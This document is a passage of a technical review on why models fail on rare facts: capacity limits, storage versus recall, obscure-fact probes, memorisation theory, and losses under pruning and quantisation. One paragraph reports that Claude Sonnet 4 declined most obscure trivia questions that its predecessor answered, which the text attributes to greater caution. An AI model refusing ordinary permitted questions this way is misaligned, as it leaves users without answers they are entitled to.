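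The theory also predicts how abrupt the switch is. For the 70-million-parameter model, the biographies would fill about 11 per cent of a memory of 140 million bits. With α = 0.283, storing all of them would raise the web text's marginal value by about 16 per cent. If the learner starts to store biographies at a share of 30 per cent, it should have all of them by about 33 per cent. Real models could well switch less abruptly. The jump in the 410-million-parameter model took place somewhere between 30 and 40 per cent, which is consistent with a more gradual change.

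Gu and colleagues also tested real facts using PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works that range from famous to obscure. They used the popularity of each fact's subject as a stand-in for how often the fact appeared in the models' training data, which nobody knows. In openly available models, the popularity below which accuracy dropped was lower for larger models, falling roughly as a power law in model size. This fits the theory, but it is much weaker evidence than the biographies provide, because the models differ in training data as well as size, and a model that answers wrongly may have stored the fact but be unable to recall it.

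### Learning more facts from less data

If a model uses its capacity for web text instead of biographies because each biography is too rare, removing some biographies should help. The remaining ones appear more often if biographies keep the same share of the training mixture. Gu and colleagues found that models learned more biographies in total when some were removed this way. But when too many remained, each was again too rare and the gain disappeared.

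Suppose that the 70-million-parameter model's threshold lies at a share of 30 per cent with 320,000 biographies. At a share of 20 per cent, the ratio r/(1 − r) falls from 0.43 to 0.25, so each biography would have to be 1.7 times as frequent within the biographical text to reach the threshold, which would mean keeping only about 187,000 of them. According to the theory, a model trained at this share on slightly fewer than 187,000 biographies should learn nearly all of them, while one trained on the full 320,000 should learn almost none.

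Rewriting the facts more compactly can have the same effect. Gu and colleagues added bare lists of each person's attributes to the training text. These lists are much shorter than biographies in full sentences, so the same amount of text repeats each fact more often. This can bring a fact above the threshold without leaving anyone out.

These interventions are strong evidence for allocation by marginal value because they change the frequency of the facts without changing the network. If the biographies were too difficult for the network, or the network were too small to hold them, discarding half of them might make the rest fit but wouldn't take the model from learning almost none to learning most. With the same architecture and the same total amount of training text, whether the model learns a given biography depends on how common that biography is relative to the rest of the text.

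Discarding biographies also gives the remaining ones more exposures, with shorter gaps between them, which complicates the interpretation. The run with 3,000 exposures shows that a low total number wasn't the whole problem, but the model may still have kept forgetting each biography before the next exposure. The effect of model size helps here because the marginal value account uses the loss on web text, and no results about biographies, to predict how fast the threshold should fall as models grow. A theory based on forgetting would also have to explain why larger models forget less, and by about the amount needed to match the fall in the threshold.

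### Pruning facts that compete with each other

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found in *Cram Less to Fit More* that a model trained on more information than it can store answers fewer questions correctly than its capacity would allow. The shortfall is larger when some facts appear much more often than others, for example when their frequencies follow a power law.

This is compatible with the ideal learner, which never wastes a bit, because the ideal learner minimises loss, and a low loss doesn't require many correct answers. Consider 1,000 people, each of whom attended one of 300 universities, and a model with room for half of the bits needed to store this information. It could store the universities of 500 people completely and guess the rest, which would give about 502 correct answers. It could also store half of the bits about everyone, narrowing each person down to about 17 equally likely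 universities, and get only about 58 right. The average loss is 4.1 bits in both cases, so when facts are equally frequent, the training objective doesn't favour the first arrangement.

Partial storage can also make a model accept false claims. Xu and colleagues consider a model that judges whether claims are true, in a world where true claims are a tiny fraction of the plausible ones and follow no pattern. If the model accepts every true claim and has only b bits per fact, it must also accept at least a fraction 2^(−b) of the false ones. With 5 bits per fact, that is at least one false claim in 32. Changing the model's confidence threshold for accepting claims can't avoid this trade-off.

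*Cram Less to Fit More* proposes using the training loss alone to select training data, limiting the number of facts and making their frequencies more equal. The method skips facts that take up space without being learnable and gives more emphasis to rarer facts that the model can learn. On partly artificial datasets, it raised the number of correct answers to the capacity limit. On Wikipedia text, a model with 110 million parameters learned 1.3 times as many facts as with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on all the data.

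The result for skewed frequencies is harder to reconcile with an ideal learner than the result for equal ones. When some facts are more common than others, storing the common ones completely gives a lower loss than storing part of every fact. An ideal learner would therefore have no half-learned facts, except perhaps near the frequency cutoff, and would answer as many questions correctly as its capacity permits. Standard training falls further short of this when frequencies are skewed than when they are equal, so real models seem to favor common facts roughly as they should but waste a good deal of capacity.

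### Training time as well as capacity

Gu and colleagues found that when the share of biographies was a little too low for a model to learn them in a normal run, training it for far longer sometimes worked. The time required rose very steeply as the share fell. The threshold in a normal run therefore depends partly on how long researchers train the model, whereas the ideal learner would never learn a fact below the threshold, however long it trained.

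Capacity and training time are difficult to separate because a shortage of one makes the other more important. Basareh and colleagues found that training slowed dramatically as they reduced a network towards the smallest width that could hold all the facts. Slow learning near a threshold is therefore compatible with a limit on capacity. But poor training can also easily look like a lack of capacity. In the same experiments, when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters needed outside the embedding table grew faster than the number of facts. With more thorough tuning, it grew more slowly than the number of facts.

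Too few exposures can also reduce the measured capacity. Morris and colleagues gave every model the same number of training steps, so each sequence in a larger dataset appeared less often. One model stored roughly 18 per cent less with 4 million sequences, or about 500 exposures each, than with smaller datasets, and about 45 per cent less with 8 million. The researchers expect further training would have closed the gap.

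Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much "junk" text. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the junk. With 300 exposures they stored 3 times less, and with 1,000 they stored 1.3 times less. The proportions of the mixture stayed the same, so the models learned more because they trained for longer.

Putting a special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss of capacity from 20-fold to 2-fold, still with 100 exposures. The token doesn't make any fact more frequent or the network any larger, so it should hardly matter to an ideal learner. Perhaps it helps the model separate useful text from junk during training, before the junk interferes with what the model has learned. A model can neglect rare items because it learns them slowly, even when it has plenty of capacity, and this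 may explain some of the neglect in mixed training.

The Wikipedia results of Ye and colleagues support the same conclusion. If the two models matched in the number of facts they learned, then under standard training a model with twelve times as many parameters learned only about 1.3 times as many facts. If both models stored the same number of bits per parameter, the larger one should have learned far more, unless the smaller one had already learned most of the facts in the data. The larger model probably had spare capacity but saw the remaining facts too few times to learn them.

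Very small models can fail in ways that neither storage nor marginal value explains well. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained tiny transformers on 50 sentences about capital cities. A model with 1,930 parameters recalled 8.2 per cent of the sentences, and one with 6,220 recalled them all. The smaller model should have had enough storage, about 3,900 bits at 2 bits per parameter. The longest sentence had 24 characters, 15 of which were the same in every sentence, so even if the other nine were random letters, the whole set would contain about 2,100 bits. A layer only 14 numbers wide may have been too narrow, or training may have failed to use the weights efficiently.

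Barron and White also trained the models on the capitals and single-digit arithmetic together. The larger model lost a little on both tasks, with recall of the capitals falling from 100 to about 88 per cent. The smaller model had solved every addition and subtraction problem when trained on arithmetic alone, but after training on both tasks it solved between 30 and 40 per cent of them and recalled 2 per cent of the capitals. A learner that allocated its capacity well could have kept the arithmetic and dropped the capitals.

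## Whether rare facts are missing from large models or only hard to recall

When researchers invent the facts and train the model themselves, they can calculate from the loss how many bits the model has stored. With real facts and commercial models, they usually have only the model's answers, and a wrong answer has several possible explanations. Suppose a language model can't say where the band Oasis played its first gig. The model may never have stored the fact, and only in that case has training dropped it. Or it may have stored the fact but fail to retrieve it for this particular question, or retrieve it only after writing out some reasoning.

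The finding that models do badly on rare facts goes back to Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, rose from 25 per cent on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55 per cent on those with about 10,000. They also retrained a smaller model after removing these documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on the questions that had had many, so frequency probably causes the difference. But the experiments measured only answers, so the rare facts that BLOOM got wrong might still have been stored in its weights.

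### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, test storage and recall with different questions about the same 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test storage, they give the model the opening of the band's article, up to the words "along with bassist", and have it continue the sentence. In a second version of this test, the model reads the same text and then answers a question about the bassist. If training stored the fact at all, the original text should be the best cue for it.

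The recall test leaves out the article. Two differently phrased questions ask for the bassist, and two ask for the band. The model answers every question eight times and passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of the two storage questions, and as recalled if it passes all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues turn reasoning off for the storage test so that the model can't work out an answer it hasn't stored. They run the recall test both with and without reasoning.

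The table shows six of the 13 models tested. Gemma 3 is a family of open models from Google with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The first four numeric columns are percentages of all facts.

| Model | Stored | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Stored but not recalled | Share of stored facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24% |
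| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the facts, so most of their errors were failures to recall them. The smallest Gemma model failed mainly because it had not stored the facts.

Larger models seem both to store more facts and to recall more of what they store. Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores but doesn't necessarily improve its recall. Yet in their own figures for the Gemma family, the share of stored facts that a model recalled directly rises with size from 6 to 47 per cent. Facts that the model stored but couldn't recall also rise, from 13 to about 32 per cent of the total, but mostly because the smallest model stores so few facts that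 it has few to fail to recall.

### Popular and rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared popular facts, the 20 per cent whose Wikipedia pages had the most views, with rare facts, the 20 per cent whose pages had the fewest. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5 per cent of the popular facts and 94.5 per cent of the rare ones. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones but only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones.

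Multiplying these figures gives the share of all facts that the model directly recalled, about 84 per cent for popular facts and 60 per cent for rare ones. If the model had stored rare facts as often as popular ones, and still recalled the same share of the rare facts it stored, this 24-point gap would have shrunk by only about 3 points. So storage explains little of the difference, at least for this model. For the three smallest Gemma models, the gap in recall was not much larger than the gap in storage.

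Frequency still has a large effect on which facts are missing. Gemini 3 Pro failed to store 5.5 per cent of the rare facts and 0.5 per cent of the popular ones, so a rare fact was eleven times as likely to be missing. The storage gap is only 5 points because both storage rates are close to 100 per cent.

The requirement to pass all four questions also affects the size of the recall gap. Suppose that phrasing makes no difference, as Calderon and colleagues found, and that success in one direction is independent of success in the other. A model that succeeds 92 per cent of the time in each direction then recalls 85 per cent of facts, and one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time recalls 64 per cent. A gap of 12 points on single questions becomes a gap of 21 points. Real successes are probably correlated, which would make this increase smaller. The storage test has the opposite effect on the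 gap, because one success out of two is enough to pass.

### What reasoning recovers

Reasoning helps most with the facts that are hardest for models to recall. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare stored facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20 per cent of those the model hadn't stored. These models also answered correctly more consistently across the eight attempts, so the improvement didn't come just from trying a wider range of answers. When Calderon and colleagues prompted the larger Gemma models to reason, the models more often got at least one answer right but less often got nearly all of them right.

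Reasoning helps models answer questions like where Oasis first played, even though these have no steps to work through. To find out why, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think." repeated many times. Compared with turning reasoning off, this raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the extra computation seems to matter. Since the phrase contains no information about the answer, whatever produced the additional correct answers was already in the weights.

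Filler never helped as much as real reasoning, and on one of the question sets it became less useful beyond about 2,000 tokens. Gekhman and colleagues found that real reasoning often lists facts related to the question. They extracted these facts, removed any that gave the answer, and had the model answer from the remaining list with reasoning off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. For example, recalling that Oasis came from Manchester might help a model retrieve the name of a Manchester club. But a model that invented a related fact was more likely to get the final answer wrong.

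### Facts that a model has only partly stored

A model can store part of a fact, but Calderon and colleagues treat storage as all or nothing. The text in their storage test may supply the part the model lacks. If a hundred words about someone's home city and career narrow the choice from 300 universities to ten, the model needs to have stored only about 3 of the 8 bits that specify the university. It would then pass the storage test with less than half of the fact in its weights, but fail when asked the question without the text.

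How often this happens is unclear. Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that seemed easy to guess from the preceding text, and the smallest Gemma model passed the storage test for only 14 per cent of facts, so the text alone is rarely enough to guess the answer. But a stronger model can make better use of the same clues, so the test may count more of its partly stored facts as stored.

Multiple-choice tests raise the same issue. *LUMOS* (2026) reports results for models whose training text is searchable, so subjects that appear in it only once can be identified. On multiple-choice questions about these subjects, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 54 per cent and one with 32 billion scored 68 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations was more accurate than the models' own answers. *LUMOS* attributes the errors to failed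 retrieval. The result is good evidence that a model can retain some information from a single mention, but picking one of four options takes at most 2 bits, far less than producing a name without any options.

If some recall failures come from partial storage, limited capacity may cause them after all. *Predictable Confabulations* models recall as detecting a stored fact's signal against interference from other facts. Under this model, recall should follow an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of the logarithm of model size and the logarithm of how often the topic appears in training. Fitted to 16 models from four families, the curve explained about 60 per cent of the variation in recall of scholarly references. It fits the improvement in recall across the Gemma models, but other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

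Yet recall can also change a lot while a network's size stays the same. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 65 to 44 per cent after further training on a specialised subject. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed the same or improved slightly. Those tests cover different facts from the trivia questions, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that much of the loss was in recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers, improved recall without supplying any new facts. The model came to give reliably answers that it had previously produced only occasionally. When further training of the same network repairs a recall failure, a shortage of capacity can't fully explain that failure.

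### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

Li (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about size in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Li reasons that nobody can work out an arbitrary fact, such as the year an obscure museum opened, from general principles. A model has to store such facts, so the number it can state should depend on how many parameters it has.

The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Li assigned the tiers using six reference models of increasing size, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. Tier 7 contains questions that none of the six could answer. Many questions in the harder tiers ask what year an institution was founded, or ask for a little-known computer scientist's research field and one piece of their work. Some of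 these scientists have only 10 to 50 citations.

Li fitted the average score A over the seven tiers with

A = α log₁₀ N + β,

where N is the number of parameters. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points, and size explained 91 per cent of the variation in scores. Li then predicted the size of each model from a fit to the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of two. A 90 per cent prediction interval extends to about 3.2 times the estimate in one direction and a third of it in the other.

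The slope of this line comes partly from how Li chose the questions. By construction, the reference model with 0.5 billion parameters answers roughly one of the seven tiers, and the one with about a trillion answers five. That alone gives about 17 points for each tenfold increase in size. The more informative result is that models from 19 different developers fall near the same line, which the construction doesn't guarantee.

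The score also doesn't set a literal lower bound on a model's size, since the 1,400 answers, at about 9 bits each, total 12,600 bits, which a few thousand parameters could hold. The size estimate is valid only if the questions are a fair sample of a much larger body of obscure facts that models store at similar rates.

Li also tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their scores followed the total number of parameters more closely than the number used for each token, as expected if the limit is storage rather than computation. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the number in use varied little across the models. When Li used the first version of the test to estimate the size of held-out models from their scores, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for parameters in use.

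### Whether better training can replace size

On many benchmarks, small models now match much larger models from a few years ago. According to one estimate, called the densing law, the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every 3.5 months. Li argues that this trend applies to skills such as reasoning, which a network can represent more efficiently, but not to arbitrary facts.

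To test this, Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, adjusting for size. Scores on the obscure facts rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The densing law would predict a rise of 1.29 points a month. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark that depends heavily on reasoning, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month.

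This rules out the densing law for these facts, but not slower progress. The top of the confidence interval is about 4 points a year, the same gain a model would get from 1.8 times as many parameters. The central estimate is equivalent to about 1.3 times as many parameters each year, and the densing law to about 11 times as many. Better training may therefore substitute for some size, though far less than it does for reasoning.

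The result also held in an independent check. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reproduced the first version of Li's analysis and found no sign of the predicted improvement under any of the alternative methods they tried. They were much less confident in the estimates of individual models' sizes. Li's code had raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said otherwise, and about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. In reply, Li agreed that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

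The figures above come from Li's revised version, which removes 89 faulty questions and no longer penalises wrong answers. It puts GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) more cautiously derives only lower bounds.

Models sometimes decline to answer, and Li's scoring treats this as not knowing. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51 per cent, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73 per cent. On tier 5, the newer model declined to answer 85 per cent of the questions and the older one 15 per cent. The newer model is more likely to have become more cautious than to have lost so many facts.

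### Different depths of the tail

Calderon and colleagues suggest that future improvements may depend less on size than on better recall, while Li finds that size remains the best predictor of performance on obscure facts. Much of this apparent conflict comes from their choice of facts. Calderon and colleagues took theirs from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles, which probably appear in every large model's training data, even for the least-viewed subjects. Li's hardest questions cover much rarer facts. GPT-5 stored 95 per cent of the Wikipedia facts but answered only 44 per cent of Li's tier 6 questions. GPT-5.5 reached 67 per cent on tier 6, but the best scores on tier 7 were between 22 and 28 per cent, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

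The effect of reasoning fits this explanation fairly well. Across 30 pairs of models with reasoning on and off, Li found that reasoning raised scores by only 2.3 points on average. The gain was largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7. If reasoning mainly helps models retrieve what they have stored, the middle tiers contain many facts that are hard to recall, and most tier 7 facts are probably missing. But in tier 6, reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 16.5 to 46.4 per cent, so even very obscure facts can be in the weights of a model that usually fails to state them. The average gain may also understate how much reasoning helps retrieval, because some models declined to answer more often when reasoning.

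A fact can be rare even when its subject is famous. For subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, the models Li tested gave the right name 73 per cent of the time but the right founding year only 47 per cent of the time. Many texts mention a well-known bridge without saying when it opened. Calderon and colleagues measured popularity by page views, which can't distinguish a subject's common facts from its rare ones.

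*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) finds something similar with 1,094 questions about obscure facts for which the sources give several different accounts. The three strongest models gave at least one documented account for more than 97 per cent of the questions, but often left others out. In the Qwen3.5 family, increasing the size from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters reduced the share of answers with no documented account from 81 to 8.5 per cent. The share with only some of the accounts rose from 17 to 59 per cent, and the share with all of them rose from 2 to 32 per cent. As models get larger, they seem to recall something about most obscure subjects well before they recall everything about them.

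For the strongest models, then, a lack of storage capacity explains few errors about facts in Wikipedia summaries. It better explains errors by small models and errors about the rarest facts. If the threshold frequency falls as a power of model size, as it did in the experiments with biographies, larger models should know rarer facts, which is the pattern Li found. But Li's test measures only answers, so the benefit of size could come partly from better recall, as it seems to in the Gemma family. Some facts may also have appeared too few times in training for a model of any size to learn them.

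Combining the two methods would help separate these explanations. Researchers could take Li's tier 6 and 7 questions, find documents in the training data that state the answers, and give models the text that precedes each answer. If large models could then complete most of the facts, the main problem would be recall, even for facts this rare. If they still failed, and larger models failed less often when trained on the same data, that would be much stronger evidence that size limits what they store.

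## Why rare examples are memorised when there is room, and lost under compression

Limited capacity favours leaving out rare items, but many networks have capacity to spare. Image classifiers often get 95 to 100 per cent of their training labels right while scoring only 50 to 80 per cent on new images. To do this, they have to fit odd pictures, and even mislabelled ones, individually. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a network with enough room should memorise these oddities, because some of them belong to types that will come up again and there is no way to tell in advance which ones.

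### The value of an example that appears once

Feldman treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations, or types. Pictures of birds, for instance, cover many species, seen close up, in foliage or in the sky. The learner doesn't know in advance how common each type is. If it has only one example of a type and can't infer the label from other types, it must either memorise that label or guess. Feldman measures memorisation of a training example as the probability that a model trained with it labels it correctly, minus the probability that a model trained without it does.

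The cost of not memorising follows from Bayes' rule. If a type has frequency α and the learner gets it wrong, the error rate on new examples rises by α. The learner doesn't know α, but it does know how many times, ℓ, the type appeared among its n training examples. Given that count, the expected value of α is

τ_ℓ = E[α^(ℓ+1)(1 − α)^(n−ℓ)] / E[α^ℓ(1 − α)^(n−ℓ)],

where E averages over the frequencies that types can have. The denominator is proportional to the probability that a type appears ℓ times, and the numerator weights this probability by α. Feldman proves that each type the learner saw ℓ times and still gets wrong adds τ_ℓ to its expected error, compared with the best possible learner.

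Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, and half of the data comes from 5,000 rare types with a frequency of 1/10,000 each. The probability that a given rare type appears exactly once is

10,000 × (1/10,000) × (1 − 1/10,000)^9,999 ≈ 0.368,

so about 1,840 of the types appear once. Together they account for 1,840/10,000, or about 18 per cent, of future examples. A learner that ignores them loses up to 18 percentage points of accuracy, or about 9 if there are only two labels and it guesses.

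In this case every example that is the only one of its type is worth memorising. To see why useless ones should be memorised too, suppose the other half of the data comes from 50 million types, each with a frequency of one in 100 million, a mixture Feldman also considers. This half contains about 5,000 examples, nearly all of them the only one of their type. Memorising them all would raise accuracy by only 0.005 percentage points.

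| Times a type appears | Rare types (1 in 10,000) | One-off types (1 in 100 million) | Expected frequency, τ_ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 1,840 | 5,000 | 0.27 in 10,000 |
| Twice | 920 | fewer than 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three times or more | 401 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |

The learner can't distinguish the 1,840 useful examples from the 5,000 useless ones. If it has room for them all, it should memorise them all, because skipping them loses 18 points. If room is short and every label takes the same amount of space, τ_ℓ is the marginal value of storing a label. A second appearance raises this value nearly fourfold, so the learner should first drop the types it has seen only once. The frequency rule also applies here, with the number of appearances replacing the unknown frequency.

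The loss in accuracy is smaller for a distribution that follows Zipf's law. With 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, about 17 per cent of the examples are the only one of their type, and ignoring one lowers expected accuracy by about 0.47/n. Ignoring all of them lowers it by about 8 percentage points, or about 7 if the learner guesses among ten labels. The argument requires some types with a frequency near 1/n. If every type were either much more common or much rarer than this, ignoring single examples would barely lower accuracy.

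Feldman extends the result to noisy labels. Memorising a label that may be wrong is still the best policy if it is more likely to be right than any other label, though the benefit shrinks as the label becomes less certain. For images, the argument also requires that memorising one example helps classify others of the same type, since the same picture rarely appears twice.

### Measuring memorisation in image classifiers

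Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). Because leaving out each example in turn would have taken millions of training runs, they trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks per dataset, each on a random 70 per cent of the examples. They estimated how far networks memorise an example by comparing how often networks classified it correctly when they had trained on it and when they had not. They used the same networks to estimate the example's *influence* on each test image, which is how much more often networks classify the test image correctly if they have trained on the example.

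They then looked for test images that depended strongly on a memorised training image of the same class, with an influence of at least 0.15.

| Dataset | Test images that depend on a memorised example | Share of test set | Number that depend on only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of these test images depend on a single training image, as the theory predicts for rare types. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang removed every training image that one of these test images depended on, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. Accuracy on the 888 dependent test images fell from 72 to 45 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. So most of these memorised examples were useful only for a few similar images.

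On ImageNet, about 32 per cent of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, probably because the memorised images include many that don't help accuracy, as the theory predicts.

Part of the benefit of memorisation is an artefact of the datasets. Feldman and Zhang found that almost all pairs of training and test images with an influence above 0.4 were near-duplicates or photographs taken together, though fewer than a fifth of the pairs had an influence that high. Memorising one copy of a picture helps a network recognise the other in a benchmark, but would help less with truly new images.

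Later surveys have qualified the theory. *SoK* (2023) points out that networks are likely to memorise all examples from the tail, but some of these do not help with any test example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the proofs that memorisation is necessary apply to typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can help a model with new combinations of rare features, in which case τ_ℓ understates their value.

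### A classifier that cannot fit the rare type

*Long-Tail Theory Under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev et al., 2023) compares a classifier that can fit a rare type of example with one that can't. Its motivating example is film reviews, each scored by its number of positive phrases minus its number of negative ones. Most negative reviews score low, but a few praise a film's promise at length before condemning it, and these score higher than typical positive reviews.

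In their model, positive examples cluster around a point μ. A share p of the negative examples clusters around −μ, and the rest, the rare negatives, cluster around 3μ, on the far side of the positives. A linear classifier draws one boundary, so it gets nearly all the rare negatives wrong. Its error stays at about (1 − p)/2 or above, however far apart the clusters are and however many dimensions the data have. With p = 0.9, that is 5 per cent. A classifier that can fit a separate cluster to the rare negatives can bring its error close to zero if the clusters are far enough apart. The difference in error between the two classifiers shrinks as the rare cluster becomes rarer.

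The linear classifier is a clear case of a simple model giving up accuracy on a rare type. But it fails because of the shape of its boundary, and adding dimensions to give it more parameters doesn't help. The better classifier also learns a cluster that may contain many training examples, which is easier than memorising an example that appears only once.

### What pruned image classifiers get wrong

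Feldman and Zhang removed training examples but kept the networks at full capacity. Compression instead reduces a network's capacity without removing examples. *Pruning* sets a fraction of the network's weights to zero, usually those closest to zero, and *quantisation* stores numbers with fewer bits.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks on ImageNet at each level of pruning. They tested whether pruning changed the accuracy on each class by more or less than the average.

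| Compression | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | n/a |
| Quantised to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 |
| Quantised to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 |
| Quantised to 8 bits (dynamic range) | 76.10% | 144 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 |

Removing 90 per cent of the weights lowered accuracy by only about 4 points, but it produced a statistically significant change in the relative accuracy of 637 of the 1,000 classes. Some classes did better than average, but the losses were larger than the gains and concentrated in fewer classes. Removing 30 per cent of the weights had little detectable effect on individual classes, because the number that passed the significance test was not much higher than the 50 or so expected by chance.

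Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation is less selective than pruning, but their figures suggest that quantisation mostly did less damage overall. At the same average accuracy of 76.46 per cent, 8-bit quantisation affected more classes than pruning did.

They also picked out the images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned ones. At 90 per cent pruning, these made up about 10 per cent of the test images. Even unpruned networks got only 40 per cent of a sample of them right, compared with 77 per cent overall. Eighty-five people described a mixture of affected and unaffected images without knowing which were which. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20 per cent of the affected images and 9 per cent of the others. Telling apart closely related classes, such as two kinds of crab, was a problem for 44 per cent of the affected images and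 9 per cent of the others.

Many of these images are difficult rather than rare. Choosing images on which networks disagree tends to select borderline cases, whatever their frequency. ImageNet has similar numbers of training images for most classes, so class frequency can't explain much of why compression harmed some classes more than others. Rare types of image within a class might explain it, but the experiment doesn't identify them.

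Hooker and colleagues found more direct evidence about frequency in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020). They trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces labelled with 40 attributes. Attributes rare in the training set were over-represented among the images that pruning affected most. *As easy as PIE* (2025) reports a similar pattern for language models that classify Reuters news articles. The most frequent class made up a much smaller share of the disagreements between pruned and unpruned models than of the whole dataset.

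### Rare facts in quantised language models

In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) measured language models' rare knowledge separately from their average performance. They rounded the activations of four models, each with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, to 4 bits. With the best settings, perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 6 to 16 per cent, and the models answered 10 to 23 per cent fewer trivia questions correctly.

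Sathyanarayanan and Xu used a rough measure of how widely known a fact is: the number of the other three models that could recall it before quantisation. After quantisation, three of the four models lost 43 to 51 per cent of the facts that no other model could recall, but only 6 to 9 per cent of those that all the others could. The weakest model lost 43 and 19 per cent respectively.

When only one model gets a question right, its answer is more likely to have been lucky, and quantisation could easily change a lucky answer. To check whether this explained the difference, the researchers compared questions on which the models had been about equally confident. The models still lost 38 to 56 per cent of the facts that no other model knew, compared with 9 to 12 per cent of the facts that they all knew.

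Random noise, like rounding, affects rare facts most. Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the rounding error in one model with random noise that had almost the same effect on perplexity. The model could no longer answer 506 of the 777 questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 227 under rounding, and it again lost little-known facts most often. Random noise doesn't depend on a fact's value, so this pattern must come from how the original model represents facts. Training probably gives common facts stronger signals and less interference, as it did for common features in small autoencoders, so they survive a disturbance that overwhelms rarer ones.

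Rounding the activations leaves the weights unchanged, so the model presumably still stores these facts but can no longer recall them, although Sathyanarayanan and Xu describe them as removed. Rounding the weights as well increased the losses on trivia in most cases, but this could reflect both lost storage and failed recall.

Severe quantisation can destroy far more than rare knowledge. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether small language models could use rare words and define them. Qwen2.5-3B could use 92 per cent of the words and define 89 per cent before its weights were quantised to about 2 bits, but could not use or define any of them afterwards. Two 3.8-billion-parameter Phi models also scored close to zero on both tests. Such a collapse does not show which knowledge is lost first.

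### When extra bits for common items don't help

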